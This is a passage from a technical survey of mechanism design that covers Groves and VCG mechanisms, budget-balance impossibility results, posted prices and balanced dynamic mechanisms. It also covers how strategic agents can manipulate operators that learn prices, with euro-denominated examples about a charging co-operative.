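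A refund that avoids this problem must not depend on the recipient's own report. *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) shows that if a mechanism is efficient and honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is best whatever the others report, the mechanism must belong to a family proposed by Theodore Groves. Every Groves mechanism pays each agent the value that the others get from the outcome, plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. VCG is one of these mechanisms, and the designer can choose only the second amount.

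In general, no choice of that amount balances the budget for all reports. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, credit Leonid Hurwicz, their own earlier work and Mark Walker with proving this in various settings. Four cases are enough to prove it for Ana and Ben. If the payments always summed to zero, the total value of the efficient outcome, which is the larger of s and b, would equal a function of s plus a function of b. The total for (0, 0) plus the total for (1, 1) would then equal the total for (0, 1) plus the total for (1, 0). But the first sum is 0 + 1 = 1, and the second is 1 + 1 = 2.

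This argument doesn't assume voluntary participation or use probabilities, so neither forcing both members to take part nor knowing the distribution of values would help. *Dynamic mechanism design* (Yoon, 2021) extends the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms to settings where private information changes over time, so repetition alone does not create a new family of efficient mechanisms.

Balance is sometimes possible with three or more agents. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, consider preferences that would fit three members choosing the size K of a shared battery. If member i values it at θ_i·K − K²/2, the best size gives a total value of (θ_1 + θ_2 + θ_3)²/6. Each term in the expansion involves at most two members, so the co-operative can include it in the payment of a member whose report doesn't affect it. With only two members, the product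 θ_1θ_2 depends on both reports, so there is no third member whose payment could include it. Laffont and Maskin conjectured that quadratic preferences were the only nontrivial case of this kind in their public-goods setting. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) identifies cases in other settings, including some auctions of several objects.

Where no exception applies, the designer can balance the budget by ignoring one agent's preferences. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) shows that, in a broad setting, every deterministic mechanism that is truthful and budget-balanced needs a "sink agent", whose values don't affect the outcome and who receives the others' payments. If Chloe is the sink in the charging auction, Ana wins and pays her 5 euros, and no value is lost. If Ana is the sink, Ben wins and pays her 3 euros, but 3 euros of value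 are lost because he values the hour at 5 euros and Ana values it at 8. Drawing the sink at random before each auction would lose an average of 1 euro of value per hour. The paper also proves that the unavoidable inefficiency vanishes as the number of agents grows.

A surplus also gives the members a reason to lie together. If Ben and Chloe both report 0, Ana still gets the hour but pays nothing, and the three can share the 5 euros she saves. Laffont and Maskin show that an efficient truthful mechanism is safe from a joint lie by all its agents exactly when its budget balances, apart from a constant sum.

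### Posted prices

Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices are "essentially the only" trading mechanisms that balance the budget in every round, make honesty a dominant strategy, and let traders refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. In a posted-price mechanism, the operator announces a price in advance, and the buyer and seller trade if both agree to it.

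When the mechanism doesn't randomise, Ben's report cannot change the price at which he buys, or he would choose the report that gives him the lowest price. Similarly, Ana's report cannot change the price at which she sells, or she would choose the report that gives her the highest. Budget balance makes these two prices equal, so the shared price cannot depend on either report.

A randomised mechanism can look very different from a posted price and still be equivalent to one. Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, describe a rule under which Ana and Ben trade with probability b − s, at the midpoint of their reports. This gives each of them the same expected utility as trading at a price drawn at random between 0 and 1 whenever both accept it. Hagerty and Rogerson's proof needed technical conditions, such as smooth payment rules, and Čopič and Ponsatí proved the result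 without them. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, extended the result to trades in several goods when the mechanism does not randomise.

This result also limits the data available to an operator who learns. With a fixed price, the operator doesn't need to ask Ana and Ben for their values, and their answers reveal only whether each value is above or below the price. The operator still needs to know something about the distribution of values to choose a good price. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that when the seller's median value is below the buyer's, a suitable fixed price achieves at least half of the possible gain.

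### Which premise each escape gives up

Posted prices give up efficiency, and an operator willing to keep a surplus can sometimes do better. The mechanism in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) keeps honesty a dominant strategy and yields a larger average gain from trade than any posted price. In this case, forbidding deficits is less restrictive than requiring exact balance.

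If honesty only has to be each agent's best strategy on average, rather than a dominant strategy, an operator who knows the distribution of types can design an efficient, balanced mechanism. However, some agents may expect to lose by taking part. If participation must also be voluntary, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still applies, and the improvement in the uniform example is only from 0.125 to 0.141 euros.

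Voluntary participation is easier to secure when ownership is shared. If Ana and Ben each own half of the hour, the proof's calculation gives a different result, because a trader with an extreme value now expects to gain by buying the other half or selling their own. Traders with values near 1/2 have the least to gain, and the gains from trade are large enough to make them willing to participate. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, find that initial ownership also determines whether efficient, balanced and voluntary trade is possible when two agents negotiate over two assets.

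Some results avoid the conflict by changing the assumptions about information or preferences. The incentive controller in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses taxes and subsidies that always sum to zero and leaves no agent worse off than at a baseline equilibrium. Neither theorem applies, because the regulator knows the welfare functions and the agents myopically adjust their actions. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) keeps private information but drops the assumption that utility is linear in money. Efficient trade is then possible if utility does not respond too strongly to private information.

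When the same traders deal repeatedly, an operator can balance the budget on average instead of in every round. Suppose Ana and Ben meet every hour with fresh values, and the co-operative runs VCG but charges each of them a flat 1/12 euro an hour. Together the fees cover the average deficit of 1/6. Each trader expects to gain 1/6 an hour from VCG, or 1/12 after the fee. They lose 1/12 in an hour without a trade, but they will accept that loss to stay in the scheme if they value each hour at least half as much as the one before. *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations* (Athey and Miller, 2007) proves that the same degree of patience is enough in general when the budget only has to balance in expectation.

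In this example, the co-operative's account would typically be about 24 euros from zero after 10,000 hours and about 240 euros from zero after a million. Athey and Miller show that under efficient trade the imbalance eventually exceeds any fixed limit, so they also design mechanisms for an account with an upper and a lower limit. When the balance is near the lower limit, the traders accept some inefficiency so that the balance cannot fall further. When it is near the upper limit, they stop trading and withdraw money. With uniformly distributed values, traders who weight each round at 95% of the one before obtain 98.9% of the possible gain, compared with 75% from the best posted price.

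This escape depends on patience and on when people can join. In *Ready to trade?*, Garrett (2023) assumes that each trader privately knows when they became ready to take part. A trader can then delay joining and pretend to have become ready later, so the mechanism must offer more to those who join at once. These extra rewards bring back the expected deficit under efficient trade, which is at least as large as the deficit from running a separate one-round mechanism each time.

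Learning algorithms can use global balance even when every trader appears only once. Lunghi and colleagues let the operator quote one price to the seller and another to the buyer. Strong balance requires the two prices to be equal, and weak balance requires the buyer's to be at least as high as the seller's. Under global balance, the co-operative could charge Ben 60 cents and pay Ana 40 in some hours, and use the profit to subsidise trades in other hours. Lunghi and colleagues measure regret against the best single fixed price, so an algorithm with no regret in the uniform example could still fall 1/24 euro an hour short of full efficiency.

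## Balanced and truthful mechanisms when the distribution is known

When honesty only has to be best on average, an operator who knows the distribution of agents' values can use the *expected-externality mechanism*. It pays each agent the average effect of its report on the others, and the others fund that payment. If the effect is harmful, the agent pays them instead. Kenneth Arrow published the mechanism in 1979, as did Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet.

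### The expected-externality mechanism in one round

Take the resale example again, with Ana's value s and Ben's value b each uniform between 0 and 1 euro. When Ben reports b, he takes the hour whenever Ana's value is lower. This costs her b²/2 on average, so he pays her that amount. Ana's report of s lets Ben have the hour whenever his value is higher, which is worth (1 − s²)/2 to him on average, so he pays her for that too. The total transfer to Ben is

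−b²/2 − (1 − s²)/2,

and Ana gets the same amount with the opposite sign. The budget balances for every pair of reports, including false ones.

If Ben reports r, he expects a utility of br − r²/2 − 1/3. The 1/3 is the average of the part of the payment that Ana's report determines. His best report is therefore r = b, and a similar calculation shows that Ana's is s. Money can pass directly between them because neither can influence the part of the payment that depends on the other's report.

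This argument relies on Ben not knowing Ana's value. If s is 30 cents and b is 80, he pays 32 cents for his own report and 45.5 for hers. If he knew her value, he would report just above it, still get the hour, and pay only 4.5 cents for his own report. The values must also be independent, an assumption Csóka (2021) stresses in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*. If a high value for Ben made a high value for Ana more likely, the average in his payment would no longer match the loss he expects to cause her.

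Some people may not want to join this mechanism, a weakness Athey and Segal (2007) acknowledge in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*. An honest Ben expects b²/2 − 1/3, so he would join voluntarily only if he valued the hour at more than about 82 cents. If he values it at 0, he expects to lose 1/3 euro. Ana expects (1 − s)²/2 + 1/6, which is never less than 1/6, so a fixed side payment from her to him can be at most 1/6. That is half of what Ben needs when his value is 0. The missing 1/6 equals the amount VCG loses on this trade.

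The problem disappears when the co-operative auctions its own hours. Suppose three members have independent values between 0 and 1 euro, again all equally likely. A member who reports v pays 2v³/3, the average loss she causes the others by winning, and the other two split it. She receives 1/6 euro on average from their payments, so her expected utility is v³/3 + 1/6. Everyone gains on average by taking part, the member with the highest value always gets the hour, and the co-operative keeps nothing. But a member who loses the auction still pays for her report, so she may lose money in a particular hour.

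### When information arrives over time

Calculating the average externality in advance no longer works if agents learn about one another before they report. In a version of an example by Athey and Segal, Ana sells Ben energy from her solar panels on two days. Supplying *x* units costs her *x*²/(2*a*), so a higher *a* makes supply easier, and only she knows *a*. Ben values each unit at 1 euro on the first day and at *v* on the second, and he learns *v* overnight. The efficient quantity is *a* units on the first day and *a* times *v* on the second, so the first delivery reveals *a* to Ben.

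Suppose a is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and v between 0 and 2. Ana's cost on the second day is av²/2, which averages v²/4 over her possible types. If the co-operative charges Ben this average, Ben can exploit what he learned on the first day. When a is 3/4 and he reports r, he receives 0.75r units and pays r²/4, so his best report is 1.5v. With v equal to 1, he buys 1.125 units instead of 0.75, and the total value of the second trade falls from 0.375 to about 0.281 euros.

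The co-operative could charge him Ana's actual cost instead, calculated from her report of a. Ben would then be honest. But if Ana receives this money, she can increase it by reporting a higher a, and her best report would be about 29% too high.

Athey and Segal solve the problem by charging Ben only for the change in Ana's expected cost that his report brings about:

(a/2)(v² − 4/3).

Here 4/3 is the average of v². Ben cannot influence that term, so he still has a reason to report v honestly. If v is unusually low, the charge is negative and Ana pays him. The charge averages zero when Ben is honest, whatever Ana reported on the first day, so she gains nothing by inflating it. She separately receives 7a/3 from Ben, his expected value from both days' energy, which gives her a reason to report a honestly.

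Their *balanced team mechanism* applies this idea to any number of agents and rounds. In every round, agents report their new private information, and the operator chooses the decision that maximises expected total value. Each agent then receives

(the others' expected value from now on, given the agent's new report) − (the same expectation, given only the previous round's reports).

The other agents share the cost equally. When an agent reports honestly, these changes average zero, so the other agents cannot raise or lower what they expect to pay for it. The agent bears the expected effect of its reports on everybody else, and therefore wants the efficient decision. The journal version, *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013), proves that the mechanism is efficient, balanced and truthful on average when each agent's value depends only on its own information.

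The operator can calculate these expectations only if it knows how types evolve. In the solar example, suppose the co-operative calculates both payments using an average of v² that is 10% too high. The budget still balances and Ben is still honest, but Ana now does best to overstate a by about 3%.

### Exploiting the balanced team mechanism

With three or more agents, honesty can be a fragile equilibrium even when the operator's model is right. Csóka considers a project that costs one agent 6 euros and is worth either 1 or 4 to each of two others, depending on their final types. It should go ahead only if it is worth 4 to both. In each round, those two agents report the current probability that their own value will be 4.

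The balanced team mechanism rewards a beneficiary for lowering this probability, because approval would cost the other agents 2 euros in total if the second beneficiary's value is 4. A beneficiary who changes its report from p to p′ receives 2q(p − p′), where q is the second beneficiary's report from the previous round. It therefore receives 2q per unit of probability when it lowers its report and pays 2q per unit when it raises it.

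Suppose both alternate between reporting 1 and 0. Each receives 2 euros for moving from 1 to 0 and pays nothing for moving back, because the other's last report was 0. Bystanders fund most of these payments, and the budget balances exactly in every round. The two don't need to agree to do this, because once one of them starts, the other has a reason to join. Csóka shows that if there is even a small chance that one of them expects the other's true probability to differ from its last report, no equilibrium of this example stays close to honesty.

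Csóka's repair processes the reports one at a time and charges each change to the agents it benefits, instead of splitting it equally. When the operator averages over the possible orders, the two colluding agents buy and sell at the same price and earn nothing by alternating. The mechanism then guarantees an honest agent a certain expected payoff whatever the others do. The guaranteed payoffs add up to the largest possible total, so no group can profit by colluding. The repaired mechanism still assumes that everybody, including the operator, knows the agents' initial types.

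### The dynamic pivot mechanism

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends VCG to the same kind of setting without requiring budget balance. Each agent's total payoff equals what its presence adds to everyone's total value, now and in the future.

Suppose a co-operative's shared battery holds enough energy for one charge. Ana values the charge at 8 euros tonight and Ben values it at 5. Chloe may need it tomorrow, and the co-operative expects her value to be 6. The best plan is to give it to Ana tonight. Without her, the co-operative would save it for Chloe, so Ana pays 6 rather than Ben's 5. Unlike a price in single-round VCG, this price depends on a forecast of Chloe's value.

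Bergemann and Välimäki prove that in their mechanism, after any history, each agent does best by being honest as long as the others are, whatever the others' current types, and no agent wants to leave. The mechanism protects agents better than the balanced team mechanism but does not guarantee a balanced budget. In the battery example, the co-operative is left with 6 euros. In hourly resale, trade in one hour doesn't affect values in later hours, so the mechanism reduces to VCG in every hour and runs the same deficit.

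It is harder still to make honesty the best strategy even when other agents lie. Ma and Kumar (2019), in *Incentive Compatibility in Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, achieve this for agents such as power plants and large consumers whose states follow linear equations with Gaussian noise and whose utilities are quadratic. They split the payments into layers so that today's report doesn't affect later utility. To avoid a deficit, they multiply one term of the VCG payment by a constant, which works if no agent is too large or too small relative to the market. The operator must know the system's parameters to compute the layers, and must choose the constant from past data, because calculating it from current bids would give agents a reason to distort those bids.

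### When patience makes trade voluntary

The earlier example of patient traders, in which two flat fees covered VCG's average deficit, assumed that Ana and Ben draw fresh values every hour. Yoon shows how much this assumption matters, using an example with two hours and no discounting. If values are fresh, the co-operative can charge each trader 1/6 euro on entry and cover the whole expected deficit of 1/3 euro. Even a trader who can't gain in the first hour will pay, because they expect to gain 1/6 euro in the second. If values stay the same, that trader expects no gain in either hour, so the co-operative can't charge any fee and loses 1/3 euro on average.

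Most real values lie between these extremes. Yoon analyses traders whose values are either 0 or 1 and stay the same from one round to the next with probability α. When trade continues indefinitely, entry fees can cover the expected deficit if traders weight each round by at least

1/(3 − 2α)

of the weight they give the one before. The required weight is 0.5 when α is 0.5, 0.83 when α is 0.9, and 0.98 when α is 0.99. More generally, enough patience makes balance in expectation possible when values move among finitely many levels, can get from any level to any other, and don't follow a fixed cycle.

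Trading more often brings the next round closer but gives values less time to change. Suppose α is 0.98 an hour and traders weight each hour at 0.95, just below the required 0.96. With six-minute rounds, their weight rises to about 0.9949, but the required weight rises to 0.9959. Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, show more generally that more frequent interaction need not help even when greater patience does. They also find that traders must have sufficiently similar expectations. If Ana privately knows that she will rarely want to sell next month, the prospect of future trade does little to keep her in the scheme.

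If participants are patient enough, the expected-externality mechanism can balance the budget exactly in every round, so no account drifts from zero. Suppose Ana and Ben use it every hour with fresh values, and Ana also gives Ben a fixed 25 cents an hour. Each gains 1/12 euro an hour on average and never expects to lose more than 1/12 euro in the current hour. They will therefore take part if they weight each hour at least half as much as the one before, the same requirement as under VCG with fees. But Ana may have to give up an hour worth nearly 1 euro to her for a net payment of only 25 cents. If she could walk away after seeing both reports, she would have to weight each hour at least 0.9 times as much as the one before to stay.

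This depends on requiring honesty to be best only on average. Athey and Miller require honesty to be best in each round whatever the other trader's value, and find that efficient trade with exact budget balance is then impossible, however patient the traders are. For a wide range of distributions, no mechanism that meets their requirement and balances the budget exactly can do better than a posted price.

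Lamba (2022), in *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade*, derives the conditions under which trade can be efficient, exactly budget-balanced and voluntary when each trader's values are correlated over time. He also considers an intermediary who can lend money to the scheme but must be willing to take part. A co-operative with a limited reserve is in a similar position to this intermediary.

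### When the operator has to estimate the distribution

An operator who learns has only an estimate of the distribution. In the one-round trade, let f be the true density of Ana's value, F(r) the probability that her value is below r, and g the co-operative's estimate of the density. If Ben reports r, the payment for his own report is

∫ s·g(s) ds, taken from 0 to r.

His expected benefit from the hour is bF(r), which depends on the true distribution. Raising r slightly increases this benefit at the rate b·f(r) and the payment at the rate r·g(r). Unless his best report is at the end of the range, it therefore satisfies

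r = b·f(r)/g(r).

Ben multiplies his value by the ratio of the true density to the estimated one, and Ana multiplies hers by the corresponding ratio for Ben's distribution. The budget still balances exactly, because whatever one pays goes to the other. Estimation error leads to untruthful reports rather than a budget imbalance, so the co-operative cannot detect it from its accounts.

Suppose Ana's values are uniform, so their density f is 1, but the co-operative estimates a density of 1.1 below 50 cents and 0.9 above. If Ben's value is 40 cents, he reports about 36 and misses trades when Ana's value is between 36 and 40 cents. If his value is 90 cents, he reports a full euro and sometimes takes the hour when Ana values it more than he does. He never gains more than about half a cent on average by lying, although the lie can be as large as 10 cents.

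Better estimates bring the mechanism closer to truthfulness. Ben's expected gain from lying is at most twice the largest error in the average payment for his report, so it vanishes if that error does. The form of the estimate also affects his reports. If the co-operative simply averaged over 100 recorded values for Ana, Ben's payment would jump at each recorded value and stay flat in between. Between jumps, a higher report would improve his chance of getting the hour without raising his payment. He would therefore always raise his report to the edge of a jump, so his reports would cluster at Ana's recorded values.

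### Exact balance through ambiguity about the payment rule

*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) proposes a way to return a surplus without knowing the distribution of values. Before anyone bids, the operator publishes several payment rules and a procedure for choosing one of them afterwards. The table applies the paper's two-rule construction to the original charging auction, where Ana, Ben and Chloe value the hour at 8, 5 and 3 euros. Negative numbers are refunds.

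| Member | VCG payment | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | −2.50 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | −2.50 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules balance the budget exactly. The proposal assumes that members know the two formulas but not how often each applies, and that they judge a report by the worst payment it could lead to. Rule A is worse for Ana, and rule B is worse for Ben and Chloe. For every combination of reports, each member's worst payment equals their VCG payment, so honesty remains best by that standard. The co-operative decides in advance which rule is worse for each member, so the construction also works when Ben or Chloe wins. The choice of which rule applies must not depend on the bids, and neither the members nor the co-operative can have any influence over it.

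If Ben instead judges reports by their average result, he has the same reason to exaggerate as under the equal refund, because his refund under rule A is half of a price that his own report sets. Odahara's construction, which fixes each member's worst rule in advance, also can't remove VCG's deficit in the resale example, because it works only on payment rules that never run a deficit.

Odahara compares it with Ruggiero Cavallo's rebate from 2006, which doesn't depend on how members view uncertainty. With three members, each gets back a third of the lower of the other two members' reports. Ana and Ben would receive 1 euro each and Chloe 1.67, so the co-operative would return 3.67 of its 5 euros and keep the rest. Odahara considers Cavallo's rebate the more robust choice where the co-operative is allowed to keep a remainder.

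Repeated use is a particular problem for the ambiguous rules because members can learn how often each one applies. Suppose they know how the co-operative selects the rule in all but a share ε of cases. Odahara proves that balancing the budget exactly without changing incentives then requires some possible payment or refund of at least S/(nε), where S is the surplus and n the number of members. In an example with bids of 9, 6 and 1 and ε = 0.2, one rule charges the winner 14 for an item worth 9 to her. In the charging auction, once members had narrowed ε to 0.01, the rules would have to include a payment or refund of at least 167 euros for an hour that Ana values at 8.

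## How agents can steer a mechanism that learns from them

An agent can manipulate an operator who learns, even when the payment rule is truthful in every round. Ana gave up nothing by doing this under the learned minimum price described earlier, but an agent usually has to give up something in one round to get a better rule in later rounds.

### Refusing a good price to get a better one

Suppose Ana is the only member who wants to charge late at night. The co-operative sells her the same late hour on two nights and tries to raise as much money as possible for repairs. The hour is worth the same to her on both nights, and the co-operative knows only that this value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12 euros. It starts with a price of 6, which maximises expected revenue for a single night. If she buys, her value appears to be at least 6, so the best price for the second night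 is still 6. If she refuses, her value appears to be below 6, so the best price is 3.

If there is only one night, Ana does best to buy whenever the price is below her value. Suppose there are two nights, her value is 8 euros, and she weights gains on the second night by δ. If she buys on both nights, her total gain is 2 + 2δ. If she refuses on the first night, she gains nothing then and 5 euros on the second, for a total of 5δ. So she does better to refuse if δ is greater than 2/3.

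When Ana's value v is above 6, she gains by refusing if v is less than 6 + 3δ. If she is patient (δ = 1), she therefore refuses at any value below 9. The co-operative's expected revenue over the two nights is 6.75 − 2.25δ euros, compared with 6 euros if it charged 6 on both nights. Learning from her decision raises expected revenue only if she gives the second night less than a third of the weight of the first. If she is patient, it lowers expected revenue to 4.50 euros.

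If the co-operative chose a cleverer rule, Ana would adapt to that too. Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, consider a seller who knows the distribution of the buyer's fixed value and announces a pricing algorithm in advance. If both sides discount the future equally, no algorithm earns more on average than the best constant price. Selling both nights as a package for 12 euros, for example, would earn the same 6 euros on average. If the buyer is less patient than the seller, adjusting prices to the buyer's past decisions can raise revenue.

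### How the seller's loss depends on the buyer's patience

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies the same problem over T rounds when the seller does not know the distribution. Online advertising motivates the work, because many ad auctions attract only one bidder, so the seller's revenue in them depends entirely on its minimum price. They cite evidence that bidders in search-advertising auctions behaved strategically and reduced the seller's revenue.

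Standard pricing algorithms offer little protection. They guarantee that the seller earns nearly as much per round as the best fixed price would have earned, taking the buyer's decisions as given. Suppose Ana refuses every price above 10 cents. The algorithm soon stops offering higher prices, and a faster algorithm stops sooner. Its regret is low because no higher price would have sold to a buyer who behaves this way, but the seller collects at most 10 cents for an hour worth 8 euros.

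Amin and colleagues therefore define *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. If Ana always values the hour at 8 euros, that benchmark is 8 euros a round. They measure her patience by T_γ, the sum of the weights she gives to all T rounds. T_γ equals T if she is fully patient. Over a long horizon, it is about 100 if she values each round 1% less than the one before, and about 10 if she values each round 10% less.

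Their lower bound says that under every pricing algorithm, strategic regret is at least T_γ/12 times the highest possible value for some buyer value. If values go up to 12 euros, a buyer with T_γ = 100 can cost the seller at least 100 euros. A fully patient buyer can cost the seller at least one euro per round, however long they trade, so regret grows linearly in T.

The proof turns any repeated pricing algorithm into a mechanism for a single sale:

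1. The seller asks the buyer for her value and works out how a buyer with that value would best respond to the algorithm over T rounds.
2. The seller draws one of those rounds at random, with probability proportional to the weight the buyer gives it.
3. The buyer gets the outcome of that round, at that round's price.

Honesty is optimal because, like the mediator described earlier, the mechanism already makes the buyer's best moves for her. It is also voluntary, because she could have refused every price. No truthful, voluntary mechanism can collect nearly the full value from every possible buyer, since buyers with high values would imitate those with low ones. For some value, revenue in the single sale falls short of that value by at least a twelfth of the highest possible value, and regret in the repeated game is at least T_γ times this shortfall.

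Sublinear regret is possible if the buyer is impatient enough. One of the paper's algorithms starts at the maximum price, lowers it slightly after each refusal and never raises it. When tuned for 10,000 rounds, it lowers the price by about 1% after each refusal. Suppose the price starts at 12 euros. If Ana is myopic, she buys as soon as it drops below 8. If she discounts by 10% a round, she does best to wait until it reaches about 7.30, and if she discounts by 1%, until it reaches about 4. For a buyer with a fixed value, the algorithm's regret is at most of order T_γ√T.

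Later algorithms have lower regret. Vanunts and Drutsa report that a seller can achieve regret of order log log T, the best possible rate, when a discounting buyer has a fixed value. For pricing with unknown demand, *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) proves a regret bound of order √T + T_γ, up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm slows the seller's response to each of the buyer's decisions. The lower bound of Amin and colleagues still rules out sublinear regret against a fully patient buyer.

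### Steering an estimate on a limited budget

Discounting limits manipulation by making later gains less valuable. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, instead limit how much an agent can sacrifice to mislead the operator. Their game would fit a household that needs ζ units of energy in an evening, of which the co-operative supplies u and Ana's own battery supplies v. Only Ana knows ζ. The costs are

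co-operative: (ζ − u − v)² + 2u² + βv²

Ana: (ζ − u − v)² + v².

Both sides are worse off if supply does not match the need, and both dislike supplying energy themselves. The co-operative also counts the strain on Ana's battery, with a known weight β.

If the co-operative knew ζ, it could get the outcome it wants by announcing how its supply will depend on Ana's. When β is 3/2, the right rule is u = (ζ − v)/3. If ζ is 13, Ana then does best to supply 4 units and the co-operative adds 3, which is the split that minimises the co-operative's cost. Since it doesn't know ζ, it replaces ζ in the rule with an estimate z, which it updates from noisy observations of what she supplies.

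Ana would like this estimate to be 39, three times the truth. The co-operative would then supply all 13 units if she supplied none, and her cost would fall from 52 to 0, while the co-operative's would rise from 78 to 338. For general β, her preferred estimate is

β(3β + 2)ζ / (β² + 2β − 2),

which differs from the truth unless ζ is zero.

To push the estimate up, she has to supply more than suits her that evening. If m is her deviation from her myopic best response, her cost in a round with β = 3/2 is

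(13/9)m² + (z − 3ζ)²/13,

plus a constant due to noise. One extra unit costs her 1.44. If the co-operative relied on that observation alone, its estimate would rise from 13 to about 15.2, and she would save 8.3 the next evening.

Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games*, had already shown that exploring first and then committing to an incentive works against a myopic agent, but that the problem is more complicated if the agent looks ahead. Güçlü and colleagues cover the cases between these two by giving the agent a manipulation budget C_T. Over T rounds, the expected total cost of the agent's deviations, which is the sum of the (13/9)m² terms in the example, cannot exceed C_T. Unlike ε in a truthfulness guarantee, which limits what Ana gains by deviating, C_T limits what she gives up.

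The co-operative announces in advance how it will calculate its estimates, and Ana chooses her deviations knowing this. Its regret is its total extra cost compared with knowing ζ, which is within constant factors of the summed squares of its estimation errors and her deviations. Güçlü and colleagues prove that the lowest worst-case regret it can guarantee is of order

max{log T, min{C_T, T}}.

Even with no manipulation, regret grows like log T, because the squared error after t noisy observations is of order 1/t and these errors sum to order log T. A budget smaller than log T does not change this rate. A budget of √T raises regret to order √T, and one proportional to T makes the co-operative lose a fixed amount per round indefinitely. Budgets that grow faster than T do no further harm, because Ana's total cost without manipulation is only of order T and she would not spend more than that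 to reduce it.

The lower bound holds because one household can imitate another. Suppose the co-operative could tell a household that needs 13 units from one that needs 13.13. Ana, who needs 13, could supply an extra 0.06 units every evening, exactly as the other household would. This costs her about 0.005 an evening, but moves the estimate to 13.13 and saves her about 0.52. As with Ana's earlier lie about her demand, the cost grows with the square of the gap between the two needs, while the saving grows only roughly in proportion to it.

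If the budget is no larger than T, it lets her imitate a type at a distance of order √(C_T/T) over T rounds. If the co-operative's estimates were accurate for both types, she would gain from this imitation, so behaving like her own type could not have been close to optimal. If its estimates do not separate the two types, the squared error is of order C_T/T per round. Either way, regret of order C_T is unavoidable for at least one of the two types.

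The noise part of the bound needs a more careful argument, because Ana's deviations depend on her type and so might reveal it. Güçlü and colleagues show that regret is still at least of order log T even with this information.

The result holds even if Ana doesn't find the best lie, as long as her total cost exceeds the minimum by at most an amount of order √(T·min{C_T, T}). This is a fixed amount per round when her budget is proportional to T. The co-operative can achieve the optimal rate without knowing her budget by correcting each observation for the effect of its own estimate, averaging all the corrected observations and keeping the result within the known range of types. But the theorem fixes the form of the incentive rule and lets the operator choose only how to estimate ζ. A different payment rule might give Ana less reason to mislead the operator.

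Manipulation can help the operator if its learning rule is poor. In one example, ζ is either 1 or −1, and the operator uses only the latest observation, without rescaling it properly. With β = 3/2, its estimate averages 46% of the true value. The agent wants the estimate to be three times the true value, so it pushes the estimate up, which partly corrects the bias. With a budget of 0.0003 per round, the agent raises the average estimate to 47.6% of the true value, and the operator's regret falls by about 0.3%. With a budget of 0.01, the operator's regret is about 6% higher than without manipulation. When β is 2, even a small budget raises the operator's regret. The operator would gain far more by fixing its estimator, since its regret in this example is about 0.146 per round without manipulation, and simple averaging would bring that to zero.

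### Low regret does not prevent exploitation

The buyer who refuses everything above 10 cents shows that a seller can have low ordinary regret and still earn almost nothing. A similar problem arises when the buyer learns and the seller manipulates, as happens when advertisers use bidding software. In *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026) call a bidding algorithm *strategically robust* if the seller's total revenue exceeds that of the best single-sale mechanism, repeated T times, by only a sublinear amount. They show that an algorithm can lack this property even if its regret is negative.

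In their example, rescaled to euros, the buyer's value changes in every auction and exceeds x with probability 1/x, for any x between 1 and 6. The best mechanism for a single sale earns 1 euro on average. The buyer can bid 0, 1 or 2 euros and pays her bid if she wins. In the first half of the auctions, the seller accepts only bids of 2. The buyer bids 2 whenever her value is above 2, so the seller earns an average of 1 euro per auction. In the second half, the seller lowers the minimum to 1. The buyer could now win every time with a bid of 1, but she still bids 2 whenever her value is above 4, so the seller earns an average of 1.25 euros per auction.

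The buyer averages about 1.49 euros per auction. The best fixed strategy, which must make the same bid for the same value throughout, would have earned her about 1.41, so her regret is negative. She does better because she adapts to the lower minimum, which a fixed strategy can't do. But she adapts too little, and the seller gains an extra eighth of a euro per auction over the whole horizon.

Cai and colleagues show that low *linearised regret* is enough to prevent this. Linearised regret scores each round by the marginal effect of changing the strategy instead of by the strategy's actual result. In any round, the seller's revenue can exceed the single-sale maximum by at most the rate at which the buyer's utility would rise if she began to scale down her chances of bidding above 0. In the second half of the example, that rate is 0.25 euros. If the total of these marginal gains is sublinear,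 the seller's total excess revenue is too.

Many standard algorithms can keep linearised regret low, so a bidder can have both robustness and low regret. Robustness alone is of little use, since a buyer who always bids 0 is perfectly robust but wins nothing whenever there is a positive minimum bid. In *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, Zhao (2026) independently obtained a similar result for bidders who know the distribution of their own values, and it extends to several bidders and other auction formats.

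### A myopic benchmark for a forward-looking agent

In *Learning to Lead*, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) consider an operator with much less information. The agent draws a new private type in every round, reports it truthfully or not, and then takes an action the operator cannot see. The operator observes only the report, the outcome and its own reward, and knows neither side's reward function. The agent knows everything, including the operator's algorithm, and maximises discounted rewards.

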